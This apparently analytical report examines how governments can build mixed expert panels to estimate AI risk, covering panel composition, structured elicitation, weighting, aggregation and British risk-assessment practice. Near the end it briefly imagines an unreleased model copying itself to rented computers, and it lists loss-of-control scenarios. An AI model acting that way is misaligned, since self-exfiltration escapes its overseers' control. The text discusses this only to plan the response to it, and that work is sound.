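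The experts agreed closely about who was best. Their ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and more experienced people were generally rated higher. But status was a weak guide to accuracy. Across the six workshops, its correlation with error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that high-status experts were closer to the truth. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

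Reputation may still be informative. Each workshop had 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to be at least about 0.4 to count as significant. In five of the six, higher-status experts tended to give more accurate final answers. The correlation between status and error averaged about −0.2 across workshops, so status accounted for about 4% of the differences in accuracy. A government that chose its experts by reputation would gain a little accuracy, but not enough to justify relying on a single eminent person.

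In most workshops, the group's average was about as accurate as the best-regarded member's answers, or more accurate. The comparison slightly favours the group, because Burgman and colleagues compared its average after discussion with that member's answers before discussion. Members' accuracy improved after discussion in every workshop. The study therefore supports asking a group and letting its members question one another, but it did not compare groups from one profession with groups from several.

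Specialist knowledge is a better qualification than reputation, but it doesn't help on every subject. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes of borders. All those periods had ended by 2022.

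| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Generalists' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes of borders and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Lower scores are better, so specialists in nuclear weapons clearly beat the generalists (well-educated people from other fields), while specialists in secession and border disputes did not. When the nuclear specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so they were not simply predicting new nuclear powers more often.

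Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in their study. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The probability scale had ten-point steps, so forecasters had to round small probabilities to 0 or 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

The study still matters for AI panels because nobody could easily have predicted which kind of specialist would do well. Forecasts of AI-assisted cyberattacks might resemble the nuclear questions, since specialists can observe who has the skills and equipment. Forecasts of AI's effect on democracy might be more like the border questions. A government that consulted only one profession would risk relying on expertise that doesn't apply to the question.

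The nuclear forecasts also show why specialists' records can be misleading. In 1997 the specialists gave an 11% chance of nuclear war within 25 years and the generalists 18%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this pattern must always hold when specialists dismiss a disaster that others take seriously. Experts who give a low probability to an AI catastrophe will likewise look more accurate every year until one occurs.

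### Diverse panels against uniform ones

A few studies directly compare mixed groups with uniform ones. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* collected two-week-ahead forecasts of cases and deaths from volunteers, some of whom described themselves as experts in modelling infectious disease or a related field. The median forecast of experts and non-experts combined was more accurate than that of either group alone, and the experts' error on cases was about 6% higher than the combined group's. The combined group was also larger, typically 8 experts and 10 or 11 others, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

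*Stakeholder diversity matters* also found that information pooled from diverse groups was better than information from less diverse ones, in this case about the state of a bonefish stock. The respondents fished for bonefish for sport or made a living from the fishery. The fishery has little or no formal monitoring, so local knowledge is unusually valuable, but any group's answers are harder to check.

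The evidence that casts the most doubt on mixing concerns demographic groups. De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, used surveys and simulations to compare small crowds. They found that a socially diverse crowd can do better than a uniform one only if, among other conditions, social identity has at least a moderate association with people's judgements. Demographic diversity usually did not make people's estimates different enough to make the crowd much more accurate.

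Profession ought to predict judgement better than age or sex does, because training and daily work determine what people learn. *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* found that people in the same social group had more similar knowledge than people in different groups. Commercial fishers, for example, may know more than others about a fishery's biology or its market. But LEAP found few differences between professions in their forecasts of AI progress, so on those questions profession may predict judgement no better than age or sex does.

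A mixed panel is more accurate than either profession alone only if the two professions' errors offset each other. Suppose engineers average 5% on some risk and officials 15%. If the truth is 10%, a panel with equal numbers of each is exactly right. If the truth is 30%, the panel is 20 points too low, while officials alone would be 15 points too low and engineers alone 25. In that second case, mixing protects the government from choosing the worse profession, but the panel is less accurate than the better one.

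Mixed panels are already the norm in health research. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviewed 287 studies and found that only 18 (6%) reported a panel drawn from a single group of experts. Researchers cited the mixture as a mark of quality, but this is not evidence that their mixed panels were more accurate.

### Adding people who know less

The strongest practical objection to mixing professions is that it may add people who know little about the question. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the limited transfer of skill between fields as a main finding of research on expertise. In their example, being able to escape checkmate has nothing to do with being able to detect fraud. A tax lawyer may be no better than a member of the public at judging whether a model can design a toxin.

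Including people who are somewhat less accurate can still improve a panel, but including people who are mostly guessing will make it worse. Take the panel of ten engineers, ten policy analysts, ten security specialists and ten lawyers, with the same illustrative correlations of 0.3 and 0.1 and the same typical error of 20 points for engineers. This panel is more accurate than 40 engineers until the typical error of the other three professions reaches about 30 points. Beyond that, the government would do better to ask only engineers.

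The best mixture also depends on the size of the panel. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models types of forecasters whose members are equally accurate and share more errors with one another than with outsiders. In a small group, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In a large group, the type whose members share the least error should dominate, because individual errors largely cancel out while shared errors remain. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) similarly found that the tradeoff between diversity and individual accuracy is linear in large groups. Neither result supports equal quotas for each profession as a general rule.

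*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* illustrates the choice between stronger records and more varied views with two pairs of people forecasting the war in Ukraine. Both members of the first pair have strong records and believe that military strength deters aggression. The second pair have weaker records, but one believes in deterrence and the other thinks that wars result from each side exaggerating the other's hostility. Superforecasters have been most accurate in elite teams, which favors the first pair. But if the theory of deterrence fails in this war, both members of that pair will be wrong.

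People who know a field best may also share an optimism about it. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasts, describes an analysis of large technology Delphi studies in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, in which experts who considered themselves the most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves slightly lower. If AI developers are similarly optimistic, people from neighbouring fields could offset that, though the analysis does not establish which group was right.

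### What equal medians leave open

LEAP's professions gave similar median forecasts of AI progress, but until the outcomes are known, we can't tell whether the groups share the same error or are all accurate. Suppose engineers and lawyers both give a median of 20% for some quantity. If the truth is 50%, both groups are 30 points too low and their error is entirely shared. If the truth is 20%, both medians are correct.

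Professions can have different medians and still err in the same direction. If engineers estimate 10%, lawyers estimate 20% and the truth is 60%, both groups are far too low. In LEAP's 2026 forecasts of how long a software task AI could complete, experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated the pace of progress.

Simply mixing two professions with the same median estimate doesn't change the median. If half the engineers and half the lawyers give estimates below 20%, so does half of any mixture of them. Mixing changes a panel's median only on questions where the professions differ, and it is unclear from LEAP's summaries whether they differ on harm.

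Kallen and Cooke's method could test this directly. Once enough LEAP questions have resolved, researchers could calculate how strongly the errors of two computer scientists correlate, and compare that with the correlation between a computer scientist's errors and a policy researcher's. If the two correlations are about equal, mixing those professions adds no accuracy. If the second is much lower, a mixed panel should be more accurate than a panel of the same size from one profession, at least on questions that resolve within a few years.

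### Different parts of one question

The best reply to sceptics of mixed panels is that professions differ more in what they know than in their final estimates. The chance of a serious AI-assisted attack depends on whether a model is capable enough to help, whether anyone tries to use it for an attack, and whether safeguards fail. Engineers know most about the first, security specialists about the second, and lawyers and officials about the third.

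Suppose the true probabilities of the three parts are 50%, 40% and 25%, which multiply to 5%. Each specialist knows one of these figures and guesses 50% for the other two.

| Expert (invented figures) | Model good enough | Someone tries | Safeguards fail | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | **50%** | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Security specialist | 50% | **40%** | 50% | 10% |
| Lawyer | 50% | 50% | **25%** | 6.25% |
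| Each part from the person who knows it | 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% |

The average of the three overall estimates is 9.6%, almost double the true figure. All three experts make the same kind of mistake about the parts they don't know, so averaging can't remove it. Someone has to combine the parts each expert knows to get the right answer, and three engineers could not have done that.

Averaging can also lose information when experts have different evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose everyone starts from a 10% chance of an attack on a power grid. An engineer learns that a new model is much better at such attacks and moves to 25%. An intelligence analyst, who doesn't know about the model, learns that a hostile group is planning an attack and also moves to 25%. Their average is 25%. But each discovery tripled the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. If the two discoveries are independent, together they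 raise the odds ninefold, to 1:1, or a 50% chance.

Tetlock and colleagues used their old forecasts to compare simple averaging with a method designed for forecasters who hold different information. That method did best over 5 and 10 years, while simple averaging was slightly ahead over 25. Their explanation is that specialised knowledge still made a difference over the shorter periods, whereas over 25 years people disagreed mostly because of random error. If the same is true of AI, mixing professions should help more with forecasts for 2030 than with forecasts for 2100. This conclusion is tentative because the samples were very small.

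A panel can also benefit from including someone who knows the answer. *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* gives the example of asking scientists whether *Variola major* will become more threatening than the coronavirus by 2030. A virologist knows that this is the smallpox virus, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980, but most other scientists would guess. If one scientist in 30 is a virologist, a random group of five has a 16% chance of including one, and a group of 40 has a 74% chance. A government that chooses its panel deliberately can simply invite one. Averaging the answers would still give the virologist's little weight against 39 guesses, so the others have to hear the reason and be free to change their minds, as the experts did in the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran.

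Forecasting research supports the general principle. Armstrong (2001) advises combining forecasts from methods that differ substantially and draw on different sources of information, especially when the forecaster doesn't know which method is best or wants to avoid large errors. Page's favourite example is Netflix's 2006 competition, which offered $1 million for improving its film recommendations by 10%. At an early stage, one leading team's best single model improved on Netflix's system by 6.8%, and a combination of its 107 models improved on it by 8.4%. The winning team, which reached 10.06%, included statisticians, machine learning experts and computer scientists. But the competitors could test every combination on real customer ratings, while a panel on AI catastrophe has almost nothing to test its combinations on.

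The accuracy argument also applies only where there is a true value, because averaging works by cancelling errors around it. There is no true value for the level of risk a country should accept. If one expert would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and another 5%, their average of 3% is a compromise between their values, not a more accurate estimate.

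## How should a government run a mixed panel on AI risk?

A government that wants engineers, security specialists, officials and lawyers to judge the same risk must choose the panel's members, ask each one questions they can answer, and decide how to handle disagreements. Britain is a useful case because a parliamentary committee, an engineering academy and a public inquiry have all examined how its officials consult experts on national risks.

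### Closed doors

For the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a committee questioned 85 witnesses and read one of the two classified versions of the National Security Risk Assessment. The committee complained that officials wrote the assessment largely behind closed doors. Nine expert groups checked some of the risks that cut across departments, but the committee found that details such as who sat on them were not readily available. Tim Watson, a witness, said officials tended to bring in a specialist whenever a group seemed to need one. He thought permanent teams from government, universities and companies might sometimes work better, because the members would get to know one another.

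The committee's account of Covid-19 shows what can happen when a small circle agrees. In the 2017 edition of the public register, officials estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, and a newly emerging disease up to 100. By 18 November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19. Officials had roughly anticipated how many people a pandemic might kill, but they had expected it to be flu. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the secretariat that compiles the assessment, told the committee that there had been "absolute consensus" on flu.

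Adding outside experts does not help if they feel unable to object. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, advisers lacked the freedom to express differing opinions, and ministers often failed to challenge the advice they received.

The Cabinet Office had already asked engineers to review the method in January 2021. Their report, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, warned of groupthink and said that the strength of outside input often depends on who is in the room. It recommended involving outside experts in the whole process and reviewing the security classification so that more people could take part. In the British process, a department drafts a rating and outside experts then review it. A panel on AI would do better to give its own estimates before seeing an official one, since a reviewer who has already seen a figure of 5%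 may not move far from it.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson criticised the choice of assumptions, an earlier stage of the process. In a summary of their 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*, they describe ranking six invented risks by expected deaths, then changing the scenario (a challenging case or the worst case), the period (one year or 50), the decision rule and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future death counts than a present one. The ranking changed in seven of their eight analyses. At a discount rate of 3%, for example, a death 50 years from now counts as about 0.23 of a death today, which lowers the ranking of slow-building dangers.

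These are value judgements, so Boyd and Wilson want officials to agree on them openly, with the public and a wide range of experts, before anyone debates the evidence or sets priorities. This matters a great deal for AI, because the time period a minister picks strongly affects the risk estimate. LEAP's median expert thought that, if progress is rapid, a catastrophe was ten times more likely by 2100 than by 2030.

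Boyd and Wilson also point out that uncertain figures are common in national risk assessments. In 2015, Swiss officials put the annual chance of a very strong solar storm at 1 in 80, and in 2020 they put it at 1 in 1,700. So uncertainty alone is a weak reason to leave AI out of these assessments.

### What Britain changed

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), officials agreed to use several scenarios for a risk where that would reduce uncertainty, look up to five years ahead for some risks, update ratings continuously, and assess chronic risks separately. The academy's findings fed into the 2023 assessment, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023). By 2025, officials were reassessing risks on a rolling basis, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

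The UK government has been slower to introduce independent challenge. The Lords committee wanted an office for preparedness, headed by a chief risk officer and advised by a standing council of experts. The government promised only to consider this, and a speaker at a later parliamentary hearing complained that ministers had not created the chief risk officer post.

In 2024 the Covid inquiry recommended "red teams", groups that try to find the flaws in a plan. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported that the members would come from outside government and have scientific, economic and social expertise. Officials tried something similar in 2026, when a red team examined the government's yearly check of its emergency capabilities for the first time (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*,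 2026).

Assessing chronic risks separately means officials do not have to force AI, a slow and wide-ranging problem, into a single dated scenario, but it also takes AI out of the process that receives the most outside scrutiny. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued after the 2023 register that the government should assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years and include extreme ones.

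### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

Once a government has chosen the panel's members, it needs a procedure. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a study of expert judgement on ice sheets and sea level, warns against going back to the unstructured panels of the 1960s. Risk analysts call these BOGSAT, short for "a bunch of guys sitting around a table".

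One well-developed alternative is the IDEA protocol, named for its four steps. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues published a practical guide to it in 2018. The protocol came from the same line of research as Burgman's workshops in Australia and New Zealand, where experts answered questions, discussed them, and then answered again.

Before the first step, the organisers write questions that future events could settle, each with a stated harm, place and period. For example, they might ask how many hospitals in the country will close for at least a day next year because of an AI-assisted attack.

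1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and answers in private. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible number, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. They also write down their reasons and sources.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the answers under code names. The group looks for misread definitions, missing evidence and reasons why the extremes might be right. Nobody has to agree.
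3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private, and may keep the first answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers with a formula.

The confidence question lets organisers convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 hospitals, with a range of 4 to 20, and the expert is 50% confident in that range. To estimate an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, or 1.6. The lower end becomes 10 − 6 × 1.6 = 0.4 and the upper end 10 + 10 × 1.6 = 26. Without this step, organisers might see a disagreement between a lawyer's wide range and an engineer's narrow one when both express the same belief at different confidence levels.

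IDEA differs from the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues ran mainly in the second step, where people talk to one another instead of reading comments. Talking suits a mixed panel because an engineer can ask a lawyer what "placed on the market" means and get an answer in a minute. But it also brings back the problem of status, since a junior official may hesitate to contradict a famous computer scientist. The main protection against this is that panelists give their second answers privately.

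Discussion probably won't resolve disagreements about fundamentals. It helped in Burgman's workshops, where the questions were factual, but it hardly moved the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI extinction. A government should expect discussion to clear up misunderstandings and spread facts, and should plan for the disagreement that remains.

### Weighting experts by their scores

IDEA usually gives every member the same weight. Roger Cooke, the mathematician who studied dependent experts with Kallen at Delft, developed a method that weights them unequally. Experts first answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will. For each question, they give three numbers, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about one true answer in ten should fall below the lowest number or above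 the highest, and the rest should divide evenly on either side of the middle one.

The organisers then calculate two scores for each expert. The calibration score measures how easily chance could explain the gap between the expert's results and that ideal pattern. It ranges from almost 0 to 1, which is a perfect match. The information score is higher for experts who give narrow ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organisers can drop anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff.

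The table shows three hypothetical experts who each answered 20 test questions. Each expert's calibration score is calculated from how many true answers fell in each part of that expert's ranges.

| Expert (invented) | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 71% |
| B | 5 of 20 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 28% |
| C | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1% |

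Expert C sounds the most precise but has almost no influence. This makes the method attractive to a government, because confident people often dominate meetings. But the method can also let one person determine most of a panel's answer.

Test questions for AI risk are hard to write because nobody can test experts on past AI catastrophes. The organisers would have to use related subjects, such as the ransomware attacks reported last year or a new model's score on a hacking test. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on resolved questions and views on long-term risk, so a high score would give little reason to trust someone's forecast for 2100. The score should be a better guide to forecasts for the next year or two.

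Cooke's method could also give one profession most of the weight in a mixed panel. If most test questions concern what models can do, the lawyers will score badly and lose their weight, even on points of law. The organisers can avoid this by testing each profession on its own subject and using the scores only to weight its members against one another. With four professions and ten questions each, they would have to write 40 questions before the panel could begin its estimates. A first panel would do well to start with equal weights and IDEA, and to add test questions as it builds a record.

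### One threat divided among the professions

Even a good procedure wastes knowledge if it asks everyone for the same overall number. Suppose the question is whether, within five years, criminals will use a widely available AI model to cut off a city's water for a day. In this example, with invented figures, technical experts put the chance that a model capable of this will be widely available at 0.8. Security experts put the chance that someone will try, if it is, at 0.5, and the chance that the water company's defences fail, if someone tries, at 0.3. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%.

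Legal experts judge whether any legal duty would change the first three numbers, rather than adding a fourth to multiply. Suppose they find that a regulator can order water companies to disconnect their pumps from the internet. Security experts think obeying such an order would cut the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.1, and policy experts see an even chance that the regulator will issue and enforce it in time. The chance of failure becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, and the overall chance falls to 8%.

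Because the parts multiply, one poor guess passes straight through to the result.

| Who answers (invented figures) | Model exists | Someone tries | Defences fail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part by its own field | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 12% |
| Engineers guess about the defences | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 24% |
| Lawyers guess about the attackers | 0.8 | **0.1** | 0.3 | 2.4% |
| Security experts guess about the model | **0.4** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6% |

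Averaging the estimates does not fix this if outsiders are in the majority. Suppose that on a panel of 12, the four security experts put the chance that defences fail at 0.3 and the other eight put it at 0.6. The panel's average is then 0.5, which makes the overall figure 20%. Outsiders should be free to question the security experts during the discussion, but only the security experts should estimate that chance.

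The government should word each part as carefully as it chooses who answers it. The security experts must assume the capable model exists. If they think of today's attackers instead and put the chance of an attempt at 0.1, the overall figure drops to 2.4%, even though nobody has made an error within their own field.

The estimate for each part is also uncertain. If the experts think 0.7 to 0.9, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.5 are plausible, the overall chance could be anywhere from 2.1% to 31.5%. The three parts are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest values, but that range covers three of the five likelihood scores on the British scale, so reporting only "12%" would suggest more precision than the estimates have.

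A chain like this covers one route to the harm and leaves out attackers who steal an unreleased model or need no AI at all. The organisers can check for missing routes by also asking everyone for a direct estimate of the harm's probability. If a security expert's direct estimate is 30% and the chain gives 12%, the expert may know of another route.

### Three ways to combine four answers

When several people answer the same question, the organisers have to choose a formula for combining the answers. Suppose four experts put the chance of some attack at 1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 9.25% and the median is 3%. A third method is the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The four odds are about 0.0101, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.429. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root gives about 0.039, which converts back to a probability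 of about 3.7%.

On the British scale the mean scores 4 and the other two methods score 3, so an official could move the risk up or down a level by choosing the formula. One person changing their mind also affects each method's result differently.

| Four answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 9.25% | 3% | 3.7% |
| 1%, 1%, 5%, 90% | 24.25% | 3% | 7.7% |
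| 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 9.0% | 3% | 1.2% |

The mean is the right choice if the government thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct figure. A single extreme estimate shifts it, whether that estimate is a well-founded warning or a mistake. The median protects against mistakes but would barely change if a security expert said 90% because of something the others had not seen. The geometric mean of odds reflects extreme estimates at both ends, but a single answer of 0% makes the whole result zero, so organisers who use it need a rule for zeros.

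None of these is always best, and the organisers should choose one before they see the answers. They also have to decide whether to give equal weight to each person or each profession. If the two who said 1% are both engineers, the 5% comes from a lawyer and the 30% from a security expert, averaging the three professions gives 12%, instead of the 9.25% from averaging the four people.

### What the panel should publish

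The panel's report should show the spread of answers next to the combined figure, because a reader who sees only "3%" can't tell that one of the four experts said 30%. It should also include the reasons given by the experts at each end. If the experts still disagree after discussion, a short minority statement is more useful to a minister than a compromise sentence.

The panel should list its members with their professions and say whether it sorted them by training, employer or what they told the organisers. It should also say how many people it invited from each group and how many agreed. The engineering academy's review is a good model for the list. It gives the names and posts of the 12 people who guided the work, so readers can see that the group was strong on engineering and climate and that nobody held a post in law.

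The panel should declare its funding and interests on the same page. The Lords committee published its members' declarations of interest and a list of its witnesses as appendices, and Mengesha and colleagues state that they received no direct funding and explain how they used an AI model in the work. Members of an AI panel should declare interests such as shares in AI companies, recent employers, research grants and membership of campaigns for or against regulation, because a company engineer and the director of an AI safety charity both have something to gain from the result.

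Most studies of AI risk don't report results by profession. A government panel can easily do so by publishing each group's size, median and range for every question. With ten people in each group, a panel can reliably detect only gaps of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. If the government asked new members the same questions each year, the combined results from five years would lower that threshold to about 0.56, which is small enough to be useful. Publishing by profession could identify people in groups of two or three, so the organisers should merge very small groups or leave out their figures. They can still label each written comment with the writer's profession but not their name.

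### Time, secrecy, interests and legitimacy

Fees are a minor cost. At LEAP's rate of roughly $230 an hour, paying 20 people for six hours each on one threat would cost about $27,000. There is also little need for a large panel. With the illustrative correlations used earlier for shared errors, a panel of 20, with five members from each of four professions, is worth about 5.4 independent experts, while a panel of 40 is worth about 6.

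Finding the right people is harder. Hargreaves told a UK Parliament committee that, with 130 risks to cover, officials could consult a vast number of academics and business leaders. He was considering letting experts volunteer information instead of forming expert groups. That would save officials' time and might reach people they had never heard of. But it would also attract the people who care most about a subject, and for AI this is a known source of bias. The government could take evidence from volunteers but still choose who gives the estimates.

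Secrecy limits who can take part. Ian Lisk, who chaired the partnership of public bodies that checks natural hazards, told the Lords committee that some of its agencies lacked the clearance to review the whole assessment. The committee thought much of the secrecy was unwarranted. Some is necessary for deliberate attacks, but dividing the threat into separate questions can limit it. Only the question of whether someone will try depends heavily on intelligence, so experts with clearance could answer it in private and give the panel a range. Because the other members couldn't examine the basis for that range, at least one independent person with clearance should challenge it.

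Conflicts of interest are most awkward for the technical part, because the people who know best what unreleased models can do often work for the companies that built them. Excluding them would lose that knowledge. The organisers can let them present evidence and answer questions, and publish the estimate with and without their votes. In the water example, suppose four company engineers put the chance that a capable model will exist at 0.6 and four independent researchers put it at 0.8. The average is 0.7, which makes the overall risk 10.5%, compared with 12% without the company engineers. Such a small gap would reassure readers. If the gap were large, the minister would know where to ask more questions.

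The panel's legitimacy depends partly on keeping estimates separate from decisions. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* lists the value judgements in even the narrowest risk assessment, such as which options to include, how to weigh different harms and how much protection is enough. Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the Lords committee that officials and ministers should keep their stages of the process separate, but that ministers must ultimately take responsibility for the priorities. For AI, that means the panel can estimate that a threat has a 12% chance of occurring, while an elected minister says publicly whether that is too high.

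### Planning without a likelihood

Some experts doubt that governments should base their AI plans on probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI is too hard to predict for officials to rank its threats reliably, and that planning for one expected scenario can fail badly. For example, British preparations for pandemic flu did not allow for the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms. They propose capability-based planning, which defence planners already use. It starts from what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, regardless of which is most likely.

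They first build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. Within each class they vary three features, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether a person approves the key action, and try to find a scenario for each combination. This guards against a list dominated by one kind of threat. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios that officials once used for national planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

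Next they define 65 capabilities, each an action on a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. Raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: would it help, could a competent government do it without special preparation, and would the response fail without it? They then score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales, giving their reasons first. Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in most scenarios without doing much damage, while a "worst-case" rule counts only the most serious scenarios.

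In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If a full study found the same, a government could start on those two before its experts agreed on how likely any AI crisis is. But the ranking can change with the rule, and choosing a rule is another value judgement. Under a rule that counts only actions that stop a crisis outright, mobilisation helped in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model, the top action, helped in 32%.

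The pilot's results are illustrative and do not show how a mixed panel would answer, because the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The researchers worked in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, whose head of AI safety sat on the Australian stress test panel, so they come from the same circle as the people behind much of the other evidence. Their criticism that Britain looks only two years ahead is also out of date for accidents and natural hazards.

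The questions suit a mixed panel well. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers tonight, someone would have to detect it, one agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the owner shut the computers down. Engineers, officials and lawyers each know part of how the response would work, and they can check much of it today, including whether the agency has that power.

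The method does not entirely remove judgements about likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, in effect treating the scenarios as equally important, and a finance minister comparing AI with flood defences will still ask how likely the crisis is. The method also takes more expert time than estimating a few probabilities. The full table has 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, with up to five ratings each. At a minute per rating, one person could need about 150 hours. The researchers suggest dividing the cases among experts, with some overlap, and using AI models to convert written reasons into scores once someone has checked the models against human experts.

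Their method lists what a government needs but not what it already has. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, assess existing capacity with indicators such as the number of cybersecurity professionals, the size of medical stockpiles and the existence of emergency plans. They tried the indicators on Australia using public data and found several areas to improve, including stockpiles for health emergencies and cybersecurity practice across government. But they could not say whether Australia's resilience was adequate, because there was no agreed standard and there were no comparable scores for other countries.
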